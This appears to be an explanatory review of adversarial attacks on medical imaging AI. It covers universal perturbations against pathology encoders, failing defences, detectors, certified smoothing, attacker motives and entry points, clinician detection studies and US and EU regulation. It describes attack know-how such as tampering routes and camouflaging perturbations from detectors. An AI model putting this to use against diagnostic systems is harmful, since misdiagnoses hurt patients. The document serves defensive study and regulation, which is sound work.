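Wang and colleagues also tested robustness tokens, a defence that Pulfer and colleagues had developed for vision transformers. A transformer turns each square of an image into a list of numbers called a token. The defence adds a few learned tokens that don't come from the image and trains them to keep the encoder's features stable under attack. The encoder's own weights stay the same, which is attractive for pathology because laboratories could keep the public encoders they already use.

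| Encoder | Accuracy under UTAP | With robustness tokens |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| Virchow | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 48.7% | 10.0% |

The tokens hardly affected accuracy on clean tiles. UNI2-h went from 97.4% to 97.3%, and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 97.2%. But under attack, Prov-GigaPath's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among nine tissue types, even though the team had trained the tokens specifically for that model.

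Wang and colleagues suggest that the added tokens create new weaknesses. It would help to know whether random noise of the same size as UTAP also disables Prov-GigaPath with its tokens. If it does, the tokens have made the encoder sensitive to almost any disturbance, not just UTAP. Either way, testing only on clean images would not have shown that the defence had backfired, because the model performed well on them.

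### Detecting attacked images

A detector flags images that look altered and requires no change to the diagnostic model. Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to distinguish clean tiles from tiles carrying a UTAP-like pattern. The smaller network (0.69 million parameters) detected 99.66% of attacked tiles and passed 98.69% of clean ones. The larger network (17.42 million parameters) detected 99.78% and passed 99.52%.

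These false-alarm rates are low per tile, but a slide has many tiles. On 1,000 clean tiles, the smaller detector would raise about 13 false alarms (1,000 × 0.0131), and the larger about 5. A laboratory that rejected any slide with an alarm would reject nearly every slide.

Counting alarms across the slide solves this problem for UTAP, because the pattern is on every tile. The smaller detector would flag about 997 of 1,000 attacked tiles, against 13 of 1,000 clean ones, so almost any threshold in between would separate the slides. Counting helps much less when an attacker alters only a few tiles:

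| Slide of 1,000 tiles | Expected alarms, smaller detector |
|---|---|
| Clean | 13 |
| One tile attacked | 14 |
| Eight tiles attacked | 21 |
| Every tile attacked | 997 |

A clean slide would often produce 14 alarms by chance, and occasionally 21. On a slide of 10,000 tiles, eight real alarms would go unnoticed among about 131 false ones. The calculation also favours the detector, because it assumes that the detector recognises attacks on single tiles as reliably as it recognises UTAP.

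It is less certain whether the detector recognises unfamiliar patterns at all. Wang and colleagues report one overall detection rate for each network, without separating familiar patterns from new ones. Their filter-resistant pattern would be a good test because it can't rely on the fine detail that the blur removes. It would also be useful to test patterns with a smaller budget or from a different source encoder, and clean slides from other hospitals, since an unfamiliar scanner or heavy compression could cause more false alarms.

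An attacker can also try to fool the detector and the diagnostic model together. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) did this against detectors that examine a model's internal features, and its attacks on medical images avoided detection. The near-perfect detector that Ma and colleagues built for older classifiers was of this type.

Wang and colleagues propose scanning the glass slide again after an alarm. If the new scan passes, someone probably altered the first file. If it fails, the laboratory scans a reference slide known to be clean. If that slide also triggers an alarm, the scanner is the likely source of the problem; otherwise, the patient's slide is. The team has not reported a trial of this procedure. If unusual tissue or staining caused a false alarm, it would probably cause another on the second scan, and the procedure would then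 wrongly suggest that someone had tampered with the slide.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes that many defences seemed secure only because they hid useful gradients from the attacker. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses, including an adaptive attack. Attackers can still use larger perturbations, which the proof does not cover.

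Randomised smoothing is the certified method that applies most easily to large models. It adds strong random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer:

g(x) = the answer that f(x + η) gives most often, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Suppose the most common answer has probability p_A and the next most common has p_B. The smoothed model g then keeps its answer under every perturbation shorter than:

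R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Length here means the ℓ2 length, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, not the largest change to any one value.

The worst case is a flat boundary between the two answers, as in the earlier example of random noise. If 90% of noisy copies fall on the correct side, an attacker has to move the image 1.28σ before the majority changes.

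#### How much a certificate covers

With σ = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Noise at this level is already severe, with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour tile by 4/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √150,528 × 4/255 = 6.1, 19 times the certified radius.

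| Change to the tile | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Certified radius in this example | 0.32 |
| 416 values changed by 4 grey levels | 0.32 |
| Every value changed by 1 grey level | 1.5 |
| Every value changed by 4 grey levels | 6.1 |
| Every value changed by 20 grey levels, UTAP's limit | 30.4 |

The certified change is only 0.2 grey levels per value when spread evenly over the tile, and 8-bit rounding would erase it. The guarantee is more useful against changes confined to a few pixels. A perturbation outside the radius may still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

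Running more copies would help only a little. If 10,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, a laboratory could state with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.9993, which would give a radius of 0.80. Certifying a radius of 6.1 from the same agreement would require a σ of about 1.9, nearly twice the full range from black to white, and that much noise would hide the tissue completely.

#### Computing costs and existing encoders

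According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying an image by random sampling takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs. At 10,000 runs per tile, a slide of 1,000 tiles would need 10 million. The certificates are also statistical. Methods typically keep the share of wrongly certified images below 0.1%, but that could still mean one wrong certificate on a slide of 1,000 tiles. LipNeXt instead limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. This gives a certificate without random sampling, but developers have to build the limit into the network, so it can't simply be added to UNI2-h or Virchow2.

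Smoothing has a related difficulty, because a model not trained on heavy noise will rarely give consistent answers under it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that developers would normally have to train the classifier on noisy images. Denoised smoothing avoids this by cleaning each noisy copy before passing it to an existing classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as highly effective for this cleaning. But this process is slow, and its errors can build up until the cleaned image differs substantially from the original.

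*Beyond Classification* (2025) places such a denoiser in front of an unmodified vision encoder and a small task-specific network, the same arrangement as most pathology tools. The denoiser would need careful checking for pathology, because under noise of 64 grey levels it has to estimate much of the fine structure and might remove a few abnormal nuclei or add normal ones. The certificate would still hold if these changes made the answer wrong, because it guarantees only that the answer is stable.

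#### Use in medicine

Pramana and colleagues describe randomised smoothing as part of SafeMed-R1 and give the formula for the certified radius, but they report only accuracy under PGD attacks and no certified radii. They say certification still takes too much computation for realistic medical workloads. No certified results for a medical imaging foundation model appear to have been published elsewhere.

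Models that answer in text raise a further problem because two reports can describe the same finding in different words. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a separate classifier, called an oracle, to group answers by meaning before counting them. Their theory allows the oracle a limited error rate. They tested the method against attacks that try to make a model produce harmful content, not against altered scans. In radiology, the oracle would have to treat "no pneumothorax" and "lungs fully expanded" as compatible but never confuse "left" with "right", and its mistakes would weaken the guarantee.

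When a user changes the list of class names for a model such as CONCH, this creates a new classifier, and the old certificates no longer apply. *Fast Certification* addresses the need to recertify quickly, but faster calculation doesn't enlarge the certified radius.

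## Who could carry out such an attack in a clinic?

Because defences are still unproven, a clinic's safety depends largely on how hard an attack is to carry out. The attacker needs a motive, a way to alter the image before the model processes it, and a suitable model for computing the perturbation. Staff must also fail to notice that the result is wrong.

### Who would gain?

Finlayson and colleagues expected the main motive to be money. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. In their scenarios, a model's answer decides a payment or an approval:

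- An insurer pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the need for it, so a dermatologist alters the images to make the model agree. As a precedent for the motive, they cite a Florida dermatologist who went to prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.
- A regulator lets a model measure tumours in a drug trial, and the company running the trial alters the scans to make the drug look effective.
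- An insurer has to cover eye surgery whenever a model finds diabetic retinopathy, so it alters mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

These attackers are insiders who handle the images as part of their work and can choose which ones to alter. Finlayson and colleagues expected them to choose borderline cases, where specialists often disagree and a reviewer would see nothing odd in the model's answer. The model's answer is probably also easiest to change in these cases.

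The argument depends on insurers and regulators letting models make decisions. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would, but this was a prediction. An attacker gains less from fooling a model that only advises the person making the decision.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, add motives such as forcing a politician to step down or sabotaging research. They also describe an attacker who alters a few scans and demands a ransom to reveal which ones. An untargeted pattern like UTAP might be enough for sabotage, but fraud usually requires the model to give a particular answer.

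### Aren't there simpler ways to cheat?

Someone who can alter an image can often submit another patient's scan instead, edit the report or bill for a procedure that never happened. Finlayson and colleagues argue that an insurer could detect swapped scans, because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and search for duplicates among past claims. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient.

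An intruder who controls a hospital's records could change the report directly, without any machine learning. Perturbing the image makes more sense for someone who controls the image but not the model's output, such as a doctor who sends images to an insurer's system. The altered image also stays consistent with the recorded output, so an auditor who reruns the model on it gets the same wrong answer.

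An attacker can also compute a universal pattern once and use it on many patients. But reusing it could make the attack detectable. If an auditor averages many tiles, the tissue fades into an even tint while the fixed pattern remains. For example, if pixel values vary between tiles with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, averaging 1,000 independent tiles reduces this to 40/√1,000, or about 1.3 grey levels, and a pattern of up to 20 grey levels would stand out. One slide may contain enough tiles for this, provided the auditor cuts them in the same places as the attacker did. The check wouldn't work against perturbations computed separately for each image.

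### How could an attacker reach the image?

Wang and colleagues identify possible entry points for UTAP along the whole path from glass slide to diagnosis. In their experiments, they used software to add the pattern directly to the image tiles, and they did not test any of these entry points in a working laboratory.

| Entry point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tiles, just before the encoder reads them | All UTAP experiments |
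| Images in transfer from the scanner | Proposed for pathology, demonstrated for CT |
| Images in storage | Proposed for pathology, demonstrated for radiology |
| Slide scanner | Proposed |
| Web portal for second opinions | Proposed |
| Glass slides and cover slips | Proposed |

In the CT demonstration, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on a hospital's internal network, with the hospital's permission, and showed that they could manipulate it. The network did not properly encrypt the images, and the hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said that encryption was "not common practice". Mirsky and colleagues also cite a McAfee researcher who showed that outsiders could modify patients' stored scans through weak web portals. These findings are from 2018 and 2019, and security may have improved since, though Finlayson and colleagues warn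 that hospital software is slow and expensive to update.

Encryption wouldn't stop an insider with legitimate access. A digital signature would help more. The scanner computes a code from the image and a secret key, and changing even one pixel makes the code invalid. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use them. Signatures also work only if the viewing or diagnostic software checks them, and they can't reveal tampering that happened before the scanner signed the image. Finlayson and colleagues make a similar point about an adversarial patch stuck to a camera lens, which would be part of the image from the start.

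The UTAP experiments alter image tiles, which in a clinic would require access inside the diagnostic software. An attacker with that access would have the least need for UTAP, because they may be able to change the software's answer directly. Altering the slide file earlier is more plausible, but the pattern would then have to survive all later processing of the file.

### Would the pattern survive?

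Wang and colleagues always matched the pattern to the tile, cropping the 256-pixel TCGA tiles to 224 pixels so that it would fit. Diagnostic software may cut tiles of another size, such as the 512-pixel tiles that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used, and then shrink them for the encoder. An attacker who altered the whole slide would have to guess these settings. If they guessed wrong, each tile would contain fragments of several copies of the pattern, possibly at the wrong scale. The UTAP article reports no test of shifted or rescaled patterns.

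It reports no test of compression either. Slide scanners commonly save images as JPEGs, which discard fine detail. Compression might therefore weaken UTAP, as the blur filter did, although an adaptive attacker might be able to compensate. Compression is less of an obstacle in radiology because, according to Mirsky and colleagues, medical scans are usually uncompressed.

The physical route is the least certain. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could add a nanoscale pattern to slides or cover slips during manufacture or distribution, but they did not make one. Doing so would be difficult. At 0.5 micrometres per pixel, a UTAP pattern is 112 micrometres wide, so covering a 15-millimetre square of tissue would take about 18,000 copies. A typical 20× scanner lens keeps a layer only about 1 micrometre deep in sharp focus, and a cover slip is about 170 micrometres thick, so marks on its outer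 surface would be badly blurred. Marks on glass also mainly block light, whereas UTAP darkens some pixels and brightens others, separately in each colour.

Kurakin and colleagues found that some perturbations survive being printed and photographed, so a physical attack on pathology can't be ruled out in principle. But nobody appears to have demonstrated one, and the results for digital tiles are little evidence of whether it would work.

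### What does a secret encoder protect?

Finding a source model is the easiest part of the attack, because the encoders and tissue tiles needed to compute UTAP are public. Releasing the encoders publicly also lets independent researchers test them, which is how this weakness was found.

Keeping the encoder secret makes an attacker less certain of success. UTAP's effect varied widely between encoders, and an attacker without access to the product can't check in advance whether a pattern works on it. Secrecy protects much less if the product uses a public encoder and the attacker can find out or guess which one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues inferred from public information that two commercial pathology tools, Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal, presumably used CNNs rather than transformers.

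Keeping the model secret also does little to stop a dishonest customer, such as a clinic that keeps submitting altered images until the answer changes. An insurer could make this harder by keeping every version of an image that a clinic submits.

Wang and colleagues write that even proprietary systems, possibly including ones regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, "can be compromised without access to the model". Their results make this plausible, but they did not test a commercial product.

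### Would clinicians notice?

A clinician could notice that the image looks altered or that the model's answer is wrong. A faint perturbation leaves the anatomy looking the same, so the wrong answer should be easier to spot. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that experts may easily catch such attacks for this reason. Wang and colleagues also rely on the pathologist's own reading as the final safeguard, but they have not tested this safeguard.

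The safeguard only works if someone can check the answer by eye. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that a pathologist can't directly check a prediction of how a patient will respond to therapy, and that the consequences of an error appear only later. The two commercial tools they name have the same problem because they predict survival. A clinician may also trust the model too much (automation bias), or never look at an image the model has sorted as normal.

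#### When the attacker changes the anatomy

Attackers can change the visible anatomy so that the image matches the answer. Mirsky and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images, to add or remove lung tumours in CT scans. The training data came from 888 public scans, and each of the two networks took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. They found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They were right in 59 of 60 readings of the authentic scans, so careless reading can't explain the errors. A lung cancer model made similar errors, finding cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missing it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

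Warning the radiologists helped only partly. On 20 further scans, half of them altered, the attack still succeeded for 70% of added tumours and 90% of removed ones, according to the results section, although the introduction gives 60% and 87%. Cruder tampering was much easier to spot. When the team used software to paste saved tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake but also called three of ten authentic scans fake.

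Zhou and colleagues did a similar study with mammograms. Their altered images caused an AI model to misclassify 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists then looked for fakes in a set that was half real and half altered. Afterwards, the radiologists studied 100 real images beside their altered versions, with the differences shown, and looked for fakes again in new images.

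| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

On average, the training raised detection of altered images only from 46% to 49%, while recognition of real ones fell from 83% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues consider the extra false alarms tolerable, but whether they are depends on how rare tampering is. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, the radiologist with seven years' experience would have about a 70% chance of spotting it but would also wrongly flag at least 500 of the real ones.

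Entirely synthetic images are also hard to recognise. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai led a study in which 17 radiologists reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. According to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, only 41% noticed the fakes when they hadn't been warned. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, their average accuracy was 75%. SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can’t Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake* reports that individual radiologists identified between 58% and 92% of one set of fakes, and that years of experience made no difference. Zhou and colleagues point out, though, that in a clinic, earlier scans and notes could expose an image that doesn't belong to the patient.

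The three studies show that people often miss altered anatomy, but none used faint adversarial noise or measured whether radiologists would accept a wrong answer from an AI model. They therefore do not show how often a clinician would overrule an AI error caused by an invisible perturbation.

### Are there any real cases?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using an adversarial perturbation against a medical imaging model in clinical use, or of someone altering a patient's scan with generative AI to cause a misdiagnosis.

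The absence of known cases eight years after Finlayson and colleagues' warning is weak evidence that such attacks are not a common way to make money. It doesn't rule out attempts, because a successful perturbation leaves no obvious trace and the wrong answer looks like an ordinary model error. It is also a poor guide to future risk, because the motive will grow if insurers or regulators give models more authority.

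Criminals also attack imaging departments in other ways. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that cyberattacks on healthcare have reached unprecedented levels and that radiology departments are particularly vulnerable. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to demand payment, so their attacks are much more likely to become known than silent changes to images. A hospital could look for silent changes by storing a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, as Finlayson and colleagues propose, and later comparing it with the image given to the model.

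## What do regulators ask about adversarial robustness?

Current binding rules for medical devices in the United States and the European Union require manufacturers to keep their products secure but do not mention adversarial inputs. More specific texts exist, but the US one is still a draft, and the EU one will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | What it contains on attacks |
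|---|---|---|
| US: section 524B | Binding since March 2023 | General duty to keep devices secure |
| US: FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Security objectives that also cover AI devices |
| US: FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Names model evasion as a threat |
| EU: medical device and in vitro diagnostic regulations | Binding | General duties on information security |
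| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Names adversarial examples |

### The US law and its guidance

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have technical features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A diagnostic tool that runs on a hospital network or in the cloud would normally qualify.

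The manufacturer of a cyber device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities discovered after the product goes on sale. It must also list the product's software components, including open-source ones, and have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. Failing to have those processes is a prohibited act under the law.

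Section 524B doesn't say whether a model is insecure if tiny pixel changes make it fail. Even if the FDA decided that it is, a manufacturer might protect the image rather than change the model, for example by having the software check a digital signature from the scanner.

The component list may not reveal a shared weakness. The law refers to software components but doesn't mention model weights, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer must list an encoder such as UNI2-h.

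FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in final form on 3 February, gives non-binding recommendations for meeting these duties. It sets out five security objectives, which also apply to AI devices: authenticity (including integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and timely updates. Integrity is the most closely related to the problem of altered images.

Two of its recommendations could matter for adversarial attacks. The first is that manufacturers treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure and address it in the design. By that reasoning, a company whose product uses UNI2-h should consider UTAP, because both the encoder and the attack code are public. The second is that manufacturers control risks for the least secure network they can expect. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted poorly encrypted CT scans in a working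 hospital, so a manufacturer can hardly assume that every customer encrypts its images.

The FDA also separates security risk from safety risk, because the possible harms and the factors to assess may differ. This separation suits adversarial attacks, since there are no documented clinical cases from which to estimate how often they happen. But the amount of documentation the FDA recommends depends only on cybersecurity risk, so a cancer classifier with few network connections might need little security documentation even though its mistakes could be serious.

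### The draft guidance on AI devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with attacks on models more directly. The agency published it in January 2025 and still marked it "Not for implementation" on its website in July 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

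According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the draft names seven AI risks that manufacturers of cyber devices should address in their submissions: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. The National Law Review reports that the draft's example of evasion is crafting input samples to deceive a model, which covers every adversarial perturbation described so far. But naming the threat doesn't settle how to test for it, and a manufacturer could address evasion with a strong white-box attack on the finished product or with a written argument that outsiders can't access the images.

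The draft's section on validation also mentions robustness, but mostly natural robustness, which is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. The FDA recommends testing how a model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as appropriate to the risk, and comparing results across hospitals and types of imaging equipment.

For foundation models, a more useful recommendation is that manufacturers explain any pre-trained model in the product, including how they obtained it and which data it was trained on. The FDA wants enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. A reviewer could use this information to check whether researchers had already successfully attacked the same encoder. But the manufacturer may not have all of it if the encoder's developer never disclosed the training data.

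The draft also describes how manufacturers can monitor a product already on the market for problems such as changes in the patient population and data corrupted by missing values or duplicate records. Monitoring might catch a universal pattern that causes errors on every slide, but it would probably miss a few altered images among thousands. Manufacturers can include a monitoring plan in any submission, but the FDA generally doesn't require one for a 510(k), the route for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency recognises that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated or the output is a prognosis.

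Manufacturers can find more practical help in AAMI CR515:2025, a document from a US association for medical technology. It gives detailed advice on threat modelling for machine-learning devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a product, how they could reach it and what harm they could do.

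### Models that write reports

Vision-language models raise further questions because they accept open-ended input and can answer the same question in different ways. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and test them. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), but the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year.

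The discussion paper starts from the view that nobody can test every input such a device might receive, so it explores an approach modelled on how clinicians are trained and credentialed. The manufacturer would first benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm its performance under real or representative clinical conditions.

Testing a model's competency as one would a doctor's could work well for ordinary use, but it is poorly suited to judging resistance to attacks. A doctor who reads 1,000 X-rays correctly will almost certainly not be fooled by invisible changes to the next one, but a model with the same record may be. A competency test for a model would therefore also need to include images altered by attacks.

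RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a US senator has released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authority over AI, but a draft bill does not bind manufacturers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the EU, radiology software normally comes under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and software that analyses tissue slides comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). Both require manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify protection against unauthorised access. As with the US law, manufacturers have to infer any duty to test for adversarial inputs from these general terms.

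Article 15 of the AI Act is much more explicit and treats natural robustness separately from resistance to attack. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion").

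Article 15 sets no perturbation budget and no minimum accuracy under attack. It also allows several kinds of defence, so a manufacturer could rely on detection without making the model itself more robust.

It is not entirely clear whether the fifth paragraph covers attacks by insiders. It opens with a general duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", but the attackers in Finlayson and colleagues' scenarios all had legitimate access to the images. The paragraph later refers to adversarial examples without specifying who made them, so a reasonable reading would include images altered by an authorised user, although a manufacturer who wanted a narrow test could argue otherwise.

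Article 15 applies to the whole diagnostic system, so the company that sells it is responsible for how the system responds to attacks, even if the weakness comes from an encoder another organisation developed.

#### When it applies to medical devices

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay to high-risk duties as one of the package's main changes. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. Diagnostic imaging normally falls under the later date.

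Medical devices are in the second group. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that their previous date was 2 August 2027, so they gained one year. An AI device counts as high-risk if the MDR or IVDR requires an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic imaging software.

Legislators also considered moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where the high-risk requirements would not have applied directly. They rejected this, so manufacturers will have to meet both the AI Act and the MDR or IVDR. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association that had campaigned for a single set of rules under the medical device laws, said this was not the outcome it had sought.

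The choice of list may matter less for robustness than the dispute suggests. Team-NB, which represents the notified bodies that assess medical devices, argues that developers would have faced the same requirements under either list, because legislators would otherwise have moved those requirements into the MDR and IVDR. Manufacturers also won't need two assessments, since the AI Act allows a notified body to check compliance with both sets of rules in one procedure.

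It is less certain whether enough notified bodies will be ready. Team-NB warns that they may need a new designation under the AI Act, and that legislators let almost two years pass without enabling national procedures for this. Assessors would also need to know how to recognise a weak attack, which is difficult even for researchers, as the uneven results in several published studies show.

Article 111 of the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before its requirements for such systems apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A pathology tool introduced in 2027 could remain in use after August 2028 without meeting Article 15. Replacing its encoder would probably count as a significant change, which might discourage the manufacturer from switching to a more robust one.

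### Britain, international principles and standards

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate the research on adversarial images and don't mention it. The MHRA has been working on new rules for software and AI since 2021, with cybersecurity as one of the topics.

The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The principles include robust cybersecurity, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and designing models to reduce known risks, including security risks. They are voluntary and too general to determine which attacks a manufacturer should test. The FDA's draft guidance cites them on a separate point, that manufacturers should measure how well clinicians and the model perform together instead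 of testing the model alone. Doing this with attacked images would help show how often clinicians overrule a model when an attack has caused an error, which is still an open question.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which is also voluntary, gives manufacturers and regulators common terms for evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge. These terms make it easier to state what a test covered, but the taxonomy doesn't set a pass mark for medical devices.

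Two international documents cover robustness testing for neural networks in general. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys the available methods, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to prove mathematically that a model's output stays within set limits. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large encoders, for much the same reasons that certified defences are.

European standards could have more influence because a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting such standards on robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start only once a condition was met, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise has fixed dates. Article 15 will therefore apply to medical devices in August 2028 even if the standards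 are late, in which case manufacturers would have to justify their own choice of tests.

### Authorised products and their public evidence

In 2025, the radiology company Aidoc announced FDA clearance for software that flags rib fractures on CT scans, and said it had built the software on its own foundation model. Other authorised imaging products may also use foundation models, because manufacturers don't have to advertise which encoder a product uses.

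The public sees much less evidence than the regulator does. For a 510(k), the FDA publishes a summary that describes the device and briefly discusses the tests. The full submission, including its security documents, generally stays confidential. If a summary reports no adversarial test, the manufacturer may have skipped the test or left it out of the summary.

The FDA's 2021 announcement of Paige Prostate, the first AI software it authorised for detecting cancer on pathology slides, shows how selective public accounts can be. The product predates the current pathology foundation models. The announcement describes a study in which 16 pathologists examined 527 slide images, 171 of them with cancer. With the software's help, they detected cancer on individual images 7.3% more often on average. The announcement doesn't mention adversarial attacks, but it is a short press release about clinical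 benefit, so the omission isn't evidence about which security tests Paige ran.

A manufacturer may have good reasons to keep some test results private, since details of a weakness could help an attacker. But hospitals then can't tell whether a product passed a demanding adversarial test or never had one, unless they ask and the manufacturer answers.

EU rules should make more information about robustness available. Under the IVDR, software for diagnosing cancer from tissue generally needs a public summary of safety and performance, although the summary doesn't have to include an adversarial test. The MDR requires no equivalent for most radiology software. From August 2028, Article 13 of the AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the manufacturer tested the system. Hospitals will receive these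 instructions with the product, but manufacturers' results may not be comparable unless standards define the tests.

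## What would a robustness test have to show before clinical use?

No regulator or standards body appears to have set a pass mark for medical imaging models under attack. Wang and colleagues call for mandatory robustness tests before deployment but don't specify a test. For now, each manufacturer has to make its own argument by identifying the harm it wants to prevent and giving evidence that an attack won't cause it.

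Published work covers some of the steps in the table, and the rest are inferences from the evidence on medical models. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025) proposes that developers write a specification before testing, with priorities that depend on the task. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains how to test a defended model and recognise a weak attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how to fit an attack to a particular defence. The last two papers come from general machine-learning research, and neither sets an acceptable error rate.

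| Step | What the manufacturer has to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which wrong answers would hurt patients | Published: *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* |
| Attacker | Goal, knowledge and access | Published: Carlini and colleagues |
| System | Every component between the image file and the answer | Published for defences: Tramèr and colleagues. Inferred for slide software |
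| Attacks | Methods, settings and checks | Published: both of these works. Inferred: use of clinical file formats |
| Acceptance limit | How many extra errors are tolerable | Inferred |
| After release | What to monitor and when to test again | Published in outline: *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. Inferred: the specific triggers |

### The harm and the attacker

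Suppose a tool searches lymph node slides for cancer, and a pathologist looks only briefly at the slides it considers clear. The most serious harm is a missed cancer. A testable claim would be, for example, that the tool misses at most 5 additional cancers per 1,000 patients when an attacker knows how it works and can change each pixel value in the slide file by up to 8 grey levels.

A single attack that causes six additional misses per 1,000 would refute this claim. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because the claim that "the model is robust" can't be refuted this way unless developers specify what the attacker may do.

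They also recommend assuming that the attacker knows the design. A defence may depend on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A scanner's signing key can meet both conditions, but a secret encoder fails the first because replacing it would mean retraining the classifier and revalidating the product. The manufacturer should therefore run white-box attacks on the actual encoder, even if it never publishes the weights.

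The limit of 8 grey levels also needs a justification, such as a test of what pathologists notice. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails under a simple pixel limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, but that passing doesn't show it will withstand them. Failure is less certain to carry over for slides, because compression or a different tile size may undo a perturbation that worked in the laboratory.

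### Testing the complete product

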